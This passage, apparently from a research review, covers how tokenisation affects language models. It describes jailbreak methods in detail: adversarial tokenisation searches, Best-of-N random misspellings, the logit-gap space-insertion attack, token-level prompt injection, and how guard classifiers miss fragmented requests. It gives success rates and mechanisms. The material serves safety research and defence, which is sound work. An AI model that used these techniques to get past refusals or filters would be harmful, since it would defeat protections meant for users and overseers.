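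The judge's verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 93 of 100 randomly chosen answers, a higher rate than for many jailbreak judges, but Tang and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy separately for repaired and unrepaired models. Glitch tokens tend to produce garbled text, so some of the improvement could come from the repaired models' answers being easier to judge.

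## The same text cut into different tokens

GlitchPatch can replace a glitch token with other tokens because models can usually read a word from pieces that the tokeniser would not have chosen. Other researchers have split whole prompts into unusual tokens. The characters stay the same, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from the token sequence alone. Models keep most of their ability to answer questions, especially in English, but the small open-weight models tested become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

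### Reading English from unfamiliar tokens

Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens of English prompts in two ways. Their random method splits the canonical tokens further, with every possible finer tokenisation equally likely. Their character-level method makes each character its own token. The table shows how much of its usual score each of three instruction-tuned models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks and separately for two kinds of question.

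| Model | Random, all benchmarks | Single characters, all benchmarks | Random, multiple choice | Random, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% |

The models rank in the same order on canonical prompts, so Zheng and colleagues suggested that stronger models are more tolerant. Scores also tended to fall as the number of tokens increased relative to the canonical tokenisation.

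These percentages overstate how well the weakest model did, because guessing on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing would have kept 29%, so only about a fifth of its lead over guessing was left. Qwen 2.5 fell from 94.4% to 90.8% on the same questions, so models of similar size can differ greatly in how well they read unfamiliar tokens.

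All three models did better on questions that call for a written answer. Models write in canonical tokens even when the prompt contains other ones, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that having these familiar tokens in the context helps a model as it continues writing.

### When other tokens work better

The canonical tokenisation does not always give the best results. Zheng and colleagues found four tasks on which Llama-3.1-8B did better with a different tokenisation, without further training.

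| Task | Canonical | Alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 7.0 |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | 7.7 |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 14.3 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | 33.7 |

For the first three tasks they used single characters, which show the model the spelling that a whole word's embedding may lack. For arithmetic they changed the grouping of digits. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. They grouped from the right instead, as people do when they write 1,000,000. One of their sums then looks like this:

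8 492 079 913 + 4 877 278 482 = 13 369 358 395.

The groups work like columns. 913 + 482 is 1,395, so the last group of the answer is 395 and 1 carries over to the next. With grouping from the left, the same sum is

849 207 991 3 + 487 727 848 2 = 133 693 583 95.

The answer has one more digit than the two numbers, so its groups no longer line up with theirs.

The gains depend on the task, even among spelling tasks. On CUTE, a benchmark of how well models understand the characters that make up their tokens, splitting the text into single characters lowered the same Llama model's score by 15.3 points.

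### The part played by instruction tuning

A base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, handles these prompts badly. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 prompts split into single characters, then checked the words in their responses against a list of the 10,000 most common English words. At best, 32% of the words were on the list. One response to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement during post-training came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

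To find out which part of this training mattered, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the model's words were on the list. The figure was 7% when they ran the instructions and responses together with no template between them, and 18% when they kept the chat template but put the opening words of a response where the instruction should be. A plain question-and-answer layout also worked. The model therefore seems to need training on instructions and answers as separate turns, with a clear mark between them.

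Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in non-canonical tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model could already recognise the words. In the second, the model was given a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens and a misspelled word in canonical tokens, and had to pick out the misspelling. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

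Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model understand the words but process them as if they were misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean prose however the user writes. On this account, models learn to understand non-canonical tokens during pre-training and to answer them fluently during instruction tuning. The experiments with altered training used one dataset and a model of only a billion parameters, so the exact conditions may differ for larger models.

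### Languages other than English

English is the easiest case because it dominates both the tokeniser's vocabulary and the training text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. They sampled from all possible tokenisations, so their random sequences could also join characters across a canonical token boundary. The table gives the average fall in score relative to the score on canonical prompts.

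| Model | Random tokenisation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and its losses here are about twice its English losses of 12.3% and 20.6%. The studies also used different tasks and sampling, so language may not explain the whole difference. But within Ghosh and Jyothi's results, performance also fell less in English than in most other languages. Qwen's accuracy on science questions stayed near its usual level in English however finely they split the text, while it fell noticeably in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

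The advantage of written answers largely disappeared. Under random tokenisation, all three models lost more on average on the two short-answer tasks than on the four multiple-choice tasks, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. When the text was split into single characters, the same was true of Llama and Qwen but not of Gemma. Either the effect depends on the benchmarks, or a model's own canonical tokens help it less in other languages.

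Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to fragmentation, which they measure as the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenisation. They took individual science questions and fitted the model

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bc* + *gF*.

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer to the question in non-canonical tokens, *c* records whether the model answered the canonical version correctly, and *F* is the question's fragmentation. A negative *g* means that non-canonical tokens reduce accuracy more on more fragmented questions. For English *g* was −1.11, so an extra 0.1 tokens per word lowers the odds of a right answer by about a tenth. It was −0.97 for Chinese, but only −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. These figures compare questions within a language, so they cannot show whether fragmentation also explains why accuracy falls more in some languages than in others. Heavily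 fragmented languages usually have less training text too, which could also explain the difference. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate such causes.

The link also does not hold where fragmentation is most severe. Qwen's tokeniser already splits nine languages, including Tamil, Bengali and Armenian, almost into single characters, and Ghosh and Jyothi left these out of the main comparison. An average Kannada sentence has about 10⁹ tokenisations under Qwen's vocabulary and 10⁵⁴ under Gemma's. On science questions in Kannada, random tokenisation lowered Qwen's score by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 12.1. Qwen's score had less room to fall because its canonical score was lower, but Qwen had also learned Kannada from tiny pieces, so splitting the text further changed little.

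Non-canonical sequences are usually longer than canonical ones, and the extra length alone might lower scores. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with non-canonical sequences of almost the same length as the canonical ones. With sequences up to 5% longer, the average loss over the 24 languages they list was about 2.8 points. Hungarian lost 7.8 points, English lost 0.1, and French improved slightly. Where the token boundaries fall therefore matters independently of length, though the effect in English was close to zero. The test cannot show how much of the original loss came from length, because a sequence of nearly canonical length probably also has fewer unfamiliar tokens.

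Ghosh and Jyothi also tested the models without having them write anything. They used each model's internal representation of a sentence to find its translation in another language, and non-canonical tokens made the matching less accurate in all three models. Larger models were somewhat less affected. On the mathematics task, the relative loss was 21.1% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 16.2% for one with 14 billion.

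### Does fine-tuning help?

As a remedy, Ghosh and Jyothi tried LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 copies of each question in different tokenisations, and tested it in all the languages in their study. They trained another version of the model on the same number of copies, all in canonical tokens.

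| Training | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, single characters | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies in varied tokenisations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

This training raised accuracy on random tokenisations by three points, and Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective mitigation. But training on canonical copies alone gave nearly two of those points. Accuracy on canonical prompts also rose just as much as accuracy on random ones, and the relative loss was unchanged. The training made the model better at science questions in every tokenisation but did little to close the gap between them. More training might narrow the gap further, since this run was small and came long after pre-training; Steger and colleagues report better results from training on varied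 tokenisations.

### Measuring the distance from the canonical tokenisation

A random sample mixes sequences that are nearly canonical with others that share hardly a token with the canonical one. *Adversarial Tokenization* separates them with an edit distance, which counts the tokens one has to insert to turn one sequence into the other. Deletions are free. If *S*(*v*) is the set of tokens in a sequence *v*, each taken together with its place in the text, and *v*\* is the canonical sequence, the distance is

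*d*(*v*\*, *v*) = the number of elements of *S*(*v*) that are not in *S*(*v*\*).

Splitting one token in two therefore gives a distance of 2. In the earlier example, the canonical tokenisation of "revolution" is a single token. The version "re", "v", "ol", "ution" is at distance 4 from it, and the version in ten single letters is at distance 10. All eight non-canonical versions lie at distances 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure depends on direction. Going from the four tokens back to "revolution" takes only one insertion.

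The number of tokenisations at a given distance from the canonical one tends to peak when the distance is about half the length of the text in characters. A uniform random sample therefore contains few tokenisations close to the canonical one. *Adversarial Tokenization* sampled separately at each distance to study these too.

The first experiment used harmless questions, such as the capital of France, with 128 tokenisations of a question drawn at each distance from the canonical sequence. A model's answer was whichever of four options it gave the highest probability. The models were small versions of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Accuracy fell smoothly with distance, with no sudden collapse on leaving the canonical sequence. The test had only 15 questions, five at each of three levels of difficulty, so the shape of the curve is uncertain, but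 the general decline agrees with the larger studies.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar tokens

The same researchers repeated the sampling with a harmful request. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that gives high scores only to relevant answers that do not refuse. The canonical tokenisation tended to score lowest, and scores tended to rise with distance from it. OLMo 2's scores kept rising, while Llama 3's rose and then fell. According to *Adversarial Tokenization*, scores fall because the request gradually loses its meaning to the model. At a moderate distance the model no longer refuses but can still follow the request, and further out it begins to lose track of the subject. This explanation is sensible, but the evidence is thin because all these results come from a single request.

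The main test covered 665 requests from three collections. It used an automated search that adjusts a request's tokenisation to make a compliant answer more probable. The table compares its average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, the largest collection, with those of three other attacks. GCG adds an optimised string of text to the request, AutoDAN adds text developed by a process modelled on evolution, and FFA puts the request into a fixed deceptive framing.

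| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical tokens) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Searched tokenisation | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Searched tokenisation with AutoDAN | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

Changing the tokens raised the score on all three models, but it was the best single attack only on Llama 3. AutoDAN and GCG did better on Gemma 2, and FFA and AutoDAN did better on OLMo 2. Adding AutoDAN's text to the searched tokens gave by far the highest score on OLMo 2 but lowered the score on Llama 3. *Adversarial Tokenization* suggests that Llama's developers may have trained it on known jailbreaks, so the wording of those jailbreaks triggers refusals that the changed tokens alone do not.

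Each score is an average over 32 answers per request, for the plain requests as well as the attacks. This avoids a common flaw in jailbreak studies, where an attack benefits from more tries at an answer. Scores from a second judge, GPT-4o mini, also rose on every model. The share of answers given the maximum harm rating went from 1.1% for canonical requests to 23.7% after the search for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2, and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2.

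A high score does not guarantee a useful answer. For one hacking request, the Llama 3 answer that StrongREJECT rated highest is a vague outline built around a "Sentient AI engine". The comparison on these collections also lacks randomly chosen tokenisations as a control, so we cannot tell how much of the rise needs a deliberate search and how much any unfamiliar tokens would produce.

Guard classifiers also lost some accuracy. *Adversarial Tokenization* took the token sequences its search had found for Llama 3 and reused them on LlamaGuard, which has the same tokeniser. LlamaGuard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical tokens and 16.2% in the sequences found by search. ShieldGemma, which shares Gemma 2's tokeniser, missed 53.3% in canonical tokens and 63.3% in the sequences found by search, so the change in tokens did not cause most of its failures.

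In a last experiment, on prompt injection, the researchers took harmless user requests, such as correcting a sentence, and appended an instruction to print an insulting or threatening phrase. On average, the three models followed the instruction between 6% and 37% of the time when it was in canonical tokens, and between 48% and 77% of the time when it was in searched tokens. Llama 3 often misspelled the phrase it printed, which fits the finding of Zheng and colleagues that models process non-canonical text as if it contained spelling mistakes.

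### How the meaning can survive when the refusal does not

A model can answer a harmful request split into unusual tokens even if it refuses the same text in its canonical tokenisation. This is possible because the probability of an answer, *p*(answer | *v*), depends on which token sequence *v* spells the text. Refusal training directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer only for the canonical sequence *v*\*, so it affects the other sequences only as far as the model generalises.

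*Adversarial Tokenization* argues that pre-training may be large enough for a model to understand text cut into unusual tokens, while refusal training may be too small for the model to refuse harmful requests in that form. If so, this is an especially clear case of mismatched generalisation, because the request is in plain English and only the tokens are unusual.

Two other studies support parts of the argument. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) surveyed three datasets used for safety training and found no deliberately fragmented prompts in them. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had edited or removed particular facts after training, and found that 38.6% of alternative tokenisations brought back the old answer. This closely resembles a lost refusal, because a narrow later change did not affect all the token sequences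 that could produce the older knowledge.

The third study shows that the choice of tokens affects what a model learns from a training step. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, trained a small Qwen model on addition by rewarding correct answers. They computed the change to the model's weights from one batch of its answers, then again after splitting about one token in 25, keeping the text and rewards identical. The two changes differed by 0.556 times as much as the changes from two entirely different batches. Nobody has repeated this measurement for refusal training, but the result makes it less surprising that what a model learns on canonical tokens carries over imperfectly to other tokenisations.

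Zheng and colleagues found that what supervised fine-tuning teaches does carry over to unfamiliar tokens, since the model answers them fluently. This seems at first to contradict the argument from scale, because supervised fine-tuning also belongs to post-training, the smaller stage. A likely explanation is that refusing requires the model to recognise something in the user's words, whereas answering in clean prose only requires it to register that its own turn has begun. The chat template marks the start of that turn with the same special tokens however the user's words are split.

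LlamaGuard's results suggest that a model can still recognise harmful requests when their text is cut into different tokens. It caught about 84% of the AdvBench requests in tokenisations found by search, although the search had not targeted LlamaGuard. Training that concentrates on recognising harm may therefore generalise further than a small chat model's refusals. *Adversarial Tokenization* proposes a more thorough remedy, making safety part of pre-training, but does not test it.

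### Who can send token numbers?

People who send text to a chat service or an ordinary programming interface cannot carry out the attack, because the tokeniser cuts their text into the canonical tokens. The search also requires the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, which many companies do not reveal. *Adversarial Tokenization* acknowledges both limits.

A service that does accept token numbers can protect itself by decoding them to text and encoding the text again. In the earlier notation, a sequence *v* that spells the text *x* becomes τ(κ(*v*)) = τ(*x*), the canonical tokenisation. This defends against altered boundaries even if decoding loses information, because the service doesn't need to recover the attacker's sequence, and canonical tokens stay the same. *Adversarial Tokenization* objects that decoding can lose information because some vocabularies contain different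 tokens for the same string; Gemma 2's has 8,381 such pairs. The main drawback is that customers lose control over tokens, which some need for their own work, such as fine-tuning.

The prompt-injection result is also harder to apply than it looks, because a hidden instruction on a web page or in an email reaches the system as text, and the tokeniser splits it into the canonical tokens. To use altered tokens, an attacker would have to change them after the tokeniser runs and before the model receives them. An attacker with that much control over a system has simpler ways to misuse it.

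People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still use the attack, because no server can force them to use canonical tokens. But as Baser and colleagues point out, they can also inspect and modify the model. They could, for example, train away its refusals. The attack is therefore one of several options, and it was not the strongest on either Gemma 2 or OLMo 2.

The attack results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The attack's effect on much larger models is unknown, and the existing evidence does not show whether size would strengthen or weaken it. Larger models read unfamiliar tokens somewhat better, which would let them answer a harmful request more capably but might also help their refusals generalise.

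### Non-canonical tokens by accident

Models occasionally produce non-canonical token sequences themselves. A model may write "T" and then "he", although the tokeniser would encode "The" as one token. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models mostly keep to canonical sequences. Dong and Qin measured how often models deviate by decoding and re-encoding the output of four models. This changed the tokenisation of up to 5.2% of the answers, but at most 0.08% of the tokens.

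In a chat, such a sequence usually disappears at the next turn, when the software sends the conversation back to the model as text. In training, re-encoding can cause the opposite problem: an agent's output can come back as different tokens from the ones the agent chose, so the training step rewards a sequence the model never produced. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training AI agents, has to deal with this mismatch. *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids it by passing token numbers between its components and never converting the model's own output back from text. Direct access to tokens is therefore routine inside such systems, but only for the people who run them. Developers can also create a mismatch by changing a tokeniser after training the model, because familiar text is then split into unfamiliar tokens.

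Tokenisation can also accidentally affect a model's answer. *Say Anything but This* (2026) analysed more than 11,000 trials in which open models had to replace words in a text. In some trials, the model wrote different tokens that spelled the same text as before, which the paper calls a "phantom edit". The user sees the model fail at a trivial task and cannot tell why, because only the token numbers have changed.

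## Misspelled and broken-up words

Only someone who controls the tokeniser can send normal text as unusual tokens, but any user can misspell a word, which usually changes the tokens too. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, a tokeniser that has a single token for "doctor" splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". A language model can often work out the intended word, though misspellings make it somewhat less accurate. It is also less likely to refuse a harmful request that contains such errors.

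### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The standard demonstration is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which randomly altered 159 harmful requests by shuffling letters, changing capitals and replacing characters. If the model refused, the researchers tried another random version, up to 10,000 times per request. The attacker only has to send text and read the replies, which any user can do.

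A model that samples its words partly at random will sometimes answer a request it usually refuses, even if the request never changes. Hughes and colleagues therefore also sent each unaltered request 500 times.

| Model | 500 unaltered attempts | 500 altered attempts | 10,000 altered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 2.5% | 56% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% | 50% |

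(The figures for unaltered attempts are calculated from the improvement factors in the paper.) These models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones. Random changes worked far better than plain repetition, as the columns show, and that finding has lasted. Many of the successes came early. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, and the whole GPT-4o run cost $9.

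Making so many attempts produces false alarms, so Hughes and colleagues read every answer their automated judge had flagged. They still counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request.

When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful Best-of-N prompt, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The altered spelling had made a harmful answer more likely, but not the most likely outcome. They concluded that the attack works because it adds variety to the input, and that no particular alteration is essential. They also got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 56% of requests using randomly varied pictures of the written request, and from its voice version for 71% using randomly varied recordings. Pictures and recordings do not pass through the text tokeniser, so broken-up words cannot fully explain why Best-of-N works.

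### Why more attempts keep helping

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original attack on three open-weight models, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the results expected if all requests had been equally hard, using the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Model | Success per attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Expected if requests were equally hard |
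|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 62% | 98.7% |

The actual rates are lower because requests differ. Some succeed almost at once, while others hold out for a long time. If *p* varies between requests, the expected success rate is

*S*(*N*) = 1 − the average over all requests of (1 − *p*)^*N*.

As the number of attempts, *N*, grows, the attack has already succeeded on the easy requests, so how fast the success rate keeps rising depends on the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that the negative log of the success rate, *S*(*N*), looked like a power law, −log *S*(*N*) = *aN*^−*b*, with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts, they could predict the text attack's success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

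*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) explains the curve by assuming that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When *N* is large, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed then shrinks in proportion to *N*^−α. For a case the study simulates, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the formula gives a success rate of 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. When *N* is large, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of requests that remain unsuccessful to about 40% of its previous value. A developer can estimate α and β from a few attempts per request and then calculate the risk from an attacker who makes many more.

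That calculation depends on the number of extremely hard requests, which a few attempts cannot reveal. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) assumes fewer of them than the beta distribution implies. In his model the exponent slowly increases with *N*, so a fixed power law fitted early will underestimate the danger later. Consistent with this, the original study's forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Biroli's own forecasts from 100 attempts stayed accurate up to 10,000, though only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

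*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a further switch for strong attacks, after which the share of unbroken requests falls exponentially. Biroli thinks this switch may come from the limited size of the test sets. In any fixed list, only the hardest request eventually remains. If each attempt breaks it with probability *p*, its chance of surviving *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially whatever the earlier pattern was.

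Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the token embeddings instead of changing letters. The tokens stayed the same, yet the models still sometimes stopped refusing. Together with the pictures and recordings, this suggests that refusals are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance, and that misspelling is the kind anyone can produce with a keyboard.

### Typing errors in ordinary tasks

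Misspellings also cause trouble when nobody is attacking the model. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, put errors into the questions of four standard tests covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and programming. They either shuffled nearby characters within words or inserted, deleted and replaced characters at random. For comparison, they made the same changes to whole tokens. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, two Mistral models and, on mathematics and programming, GPT-4 Turbo.

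Noise reduced accuracy more than shuffling did, and errors in characters generally reduced it more than errors in tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate when the letters within words were out of order. But every model lost accuracy when the noise affected characters. The errors were more frequent than in most people's typing, so the experiment is better evidence of which errors are worse than of how much accuracy an ordinary user loses.

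Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, whereas noise removes some and adds false ones, which probably explains part of the difference. Tokenisation adds another difficulty, because the embeddings of a word's pieces may not add up to the embedding of the whole word. Chai and colleagues compared the embedding of "assignment" with the sum of the embeddings of "assign" and "ment". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.21. A model therefore has to learn that the pieces together mean the same as the whole word. It may still learn this, because its later layers combine neighbouring tokens.

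Chai and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges so that the model sees words in smaller pieces. Skipping about a fifth of the merges often improved the model's performance on tasks such as naming the fourth letter of a word. They present this as a way to make models more robust, but they did not run the typing-error tests on the fine-tuned model.

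### The logit gap

Chai and colleagues measured how spelling errors affect answers, while Li, Wu and Liu, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied how these errors affect refusals. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, they propose that a misspelling breaks a dangerous word into pieces, which don't trigger the refusal the whole word would have caused, because safety training contained only clean text. This is a detailed version of mismatched generalisation, and they test each step separately.

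Their main measure concerns the first word of the reply. Before a model picks a token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Let *R* be a set of tokens that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and *A* a set that often open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The logit gap is

Gap = (the highest logit in *R*) − (the highest logit in *A*).

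A positive gap means the model is more likely to open with a refusal word. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the most likely refusal word is e^Gap times as probable as the most likely compliant one. In one of the paper's examples, adding eight spaces changed the gap from 23 to −5, so the refusal word went from about ten billion times as probable as the compliant word to about 1/150 as probable.

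The gap only roughly predicts whether the full answer will be a refusal. "I" counts as a refusal word, although it can also open a helpful reply, and a model that begins with "Sure" can still go on to refuse. Li, Wu and Liu tested the measure on 100 harmful requests to each of four models. A randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 98% for Llama-3.1-8B but only 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

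They then took 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used an automated search that added spaces inside words to shrink the gap. Adding a space leaves every letter in place but forces the tokeniser to split the word there. A language model rated the resulting answers for four of the five models.

| Model | Positive gap at first | Gap reversed | Answers judged | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
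|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 | 46 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 | 39 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 | 41 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 | – | – | – |

The search reversed the gap for 80% to 100% of the requests that had a positive one, which is not very surprising because it was designed to reverse the gap. Of the 167 judged answers, 48% were harmful (18% fully and 30% partly). The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, too little to tell whether an answer that seemed to comply at first went on to give usable instructions or ended in a refusal.

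This search requires the model's logits, which most users of a commercial service cannot see. Random changes can also reverse the gap. With 20 random versions of each request, scrambling letters reversed it for 88% of requests to Qwen-3-4B, and randomly placed spaces did so for 29%. But in a separate test of 200 requests to the same model, scrambling led to a fully harmful answer for only one. Evidently, it is much easier to make a model drop its opening refusal than to get a harmful answer from it.

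### Which characters matter

Li, Wu and Liu replaced single letters in the requests to see where the gap is vulnerable. They tried about 26 substitutes at every position, for a total of 520,232 changes across four models. Every change altered the tokens, but only 13% to 25% of the changes, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than 1. Altering the tokens is therefore not enough to move the gap that far, and it also matters which word they belong to.

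They report that the sensitive positions were mostly in words that signal danger, as labelled by a separate model that was not given the gaps. But the sensitivity was less concentrated than this suggests, since between 35% and 63% of positions had at least one substitute that moved the gap by more than 1. It would take many shifts of that size to close a gap that starts near 15.

A more direct test changed one word per attempt, either a dangerous word or a neutral one, with up to 200 attempts at each of 200 requests. Changing a dangerous word removed the refusal more often than changing a neutral one on all six models. The success rates for dangerous and neutral words were 41% and 13% on Llama-3.1-8B, 83% and 66% on Gemma-3-4B, and 30% and 12% on Qwen-2.5-72B, the only large model in the study. Neutral words also matter, since changing them alone removed the refusal for two thirds of the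 requests to Gemma.

These rates count every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. This is a lenient test, and *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* found that it gave higher success rates than a model judge on attacks against four commercial models. It may also favour the expected result, because a model that cannot make out the key word may reply that the message contains a typo, which counts as a success even though the answer is not harmful. When a model judged the answers instead, dangerous words still had higher success rates on four of the six models, but there was no difference on Mistral and a slight difference in the opposite direction on Qwen-2.5-72B.

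Li, Wu and Liu also tried to separate the effect of splitting a word from that of disturbing the text around it. They added eight kinds of unusual Unicode characters, which put extra tokens next to the dangerous words but left the words whole. This moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for ordinary spaces inside words. The difference suggests that splitting words has a larger effect, but it was measured only on Qwen-3-4B. *Adversarial Tokenization* provides stronger support, because moving the token boundaries alone led to more harmful answers.

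### Where the refusal comes from

Pieces of words may weaken the refusal simply because they are rarer in pre-training text than whole words. Li, Wu and Liu tried to rule this out by measuring the gap in base models, before any post-training. On clean harmful requests, the gap was between 1.6 and 2.6, compared with 9.0 to 15.7 in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so post-training creates most of the tendency to refuse. But rarity could still matter, because the post-trained model has to recognise the dangerous word using what it learned about its tokens in pre-training, and that knowledge could be weaker for rare pieces.

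To locate the damage inside the network, they used activation patching. They ran the clean request and saved the model's internal state after one layer. Then they ran the broken-up request, replaced its state after that layer with the saved one, and measured how much of the gap came back:

share restored = (Gap patched − Gap broken-up) / (Gap clean − Gap broken-up).

If the clean gap is 15 and patching raises the broken-up gap from −5 to 0, patching has restored 5 of the 20 points lost, so the share is 25%. They repeated this for every layer and recorded how much each one added.

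The paper concludes that the disturbed signal sits in the last 30% of the layers. Its calculation of how far each layer pushes the output towards refusal or compliance supports this better than the patching experiment does, because the late layers supply most of the push towards refusal. In the patching experiment, the layer that added most was number 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B, 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 of 32 in Llama and 9 of 32 in Mistral. It was the last layer only in Gemma. The middle layers may pass on what the request is about and the late layers may turn that into a refusal, but 20 requests per model, with margins of error of about 20 points, are too few to establish this.

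Li, Wu and Liu also suggest that damage is concentrated in single layers in Qwen and Gemma but spread over many in Llama and Mistral, and they say that Llama and Mistral both use the SentencePiece tokeniser. This is wrong for Llama 3.1. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser, with 28,000 added for other languages. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) independently found that Llama 3 extends GPT-3.5's merge list, and *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes Llama 3 and 3.1 as sharing the new design. Under the labels that Li, Wu and Liu use, Llama therefore belongs with Qwen, and the supposed link between tokeniser and pattern of damage no longer holds. They had already cautioned that five models could not prove such a link. The correction does not affect their main argument, because Llama's tokeniser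 also builds words by merging.

### What the safety training left out

The last step in the argument is that safety training contains no broken-up words. Li, Wu and Liu scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for digits in place of letters, strange capitals and spaces inside words, and found no deliberate cases. When they tested the scanner on artificial examples, it caught nearly all the digits and capitals, but only 30% of prompts with three added spaces, 53% of those with six and all of those with ten. They argue that attacks need at least ten spaces to work, but their leading example needed eight.

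The scanner did not check for scrambled letters or everyday typing errors either, so the datasets may contain many ordinary misspellings. The developers of the five models have not published their safety data, so the public datasets are only a stand-in for it.

The argument also depends on the models understanding the requests they fail to refuse. When shown 20 dangerous words split into pieces, the five models identified between 30% (Gemma) and 60% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of them. Li, Wu and Liu describe this as substantial understanding, but they did not test the same words intact, so it is unclear how much the splitting reduced recognition. A split word should be easier to understand in a full request, which gives more context.

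### Training on misspelled requests

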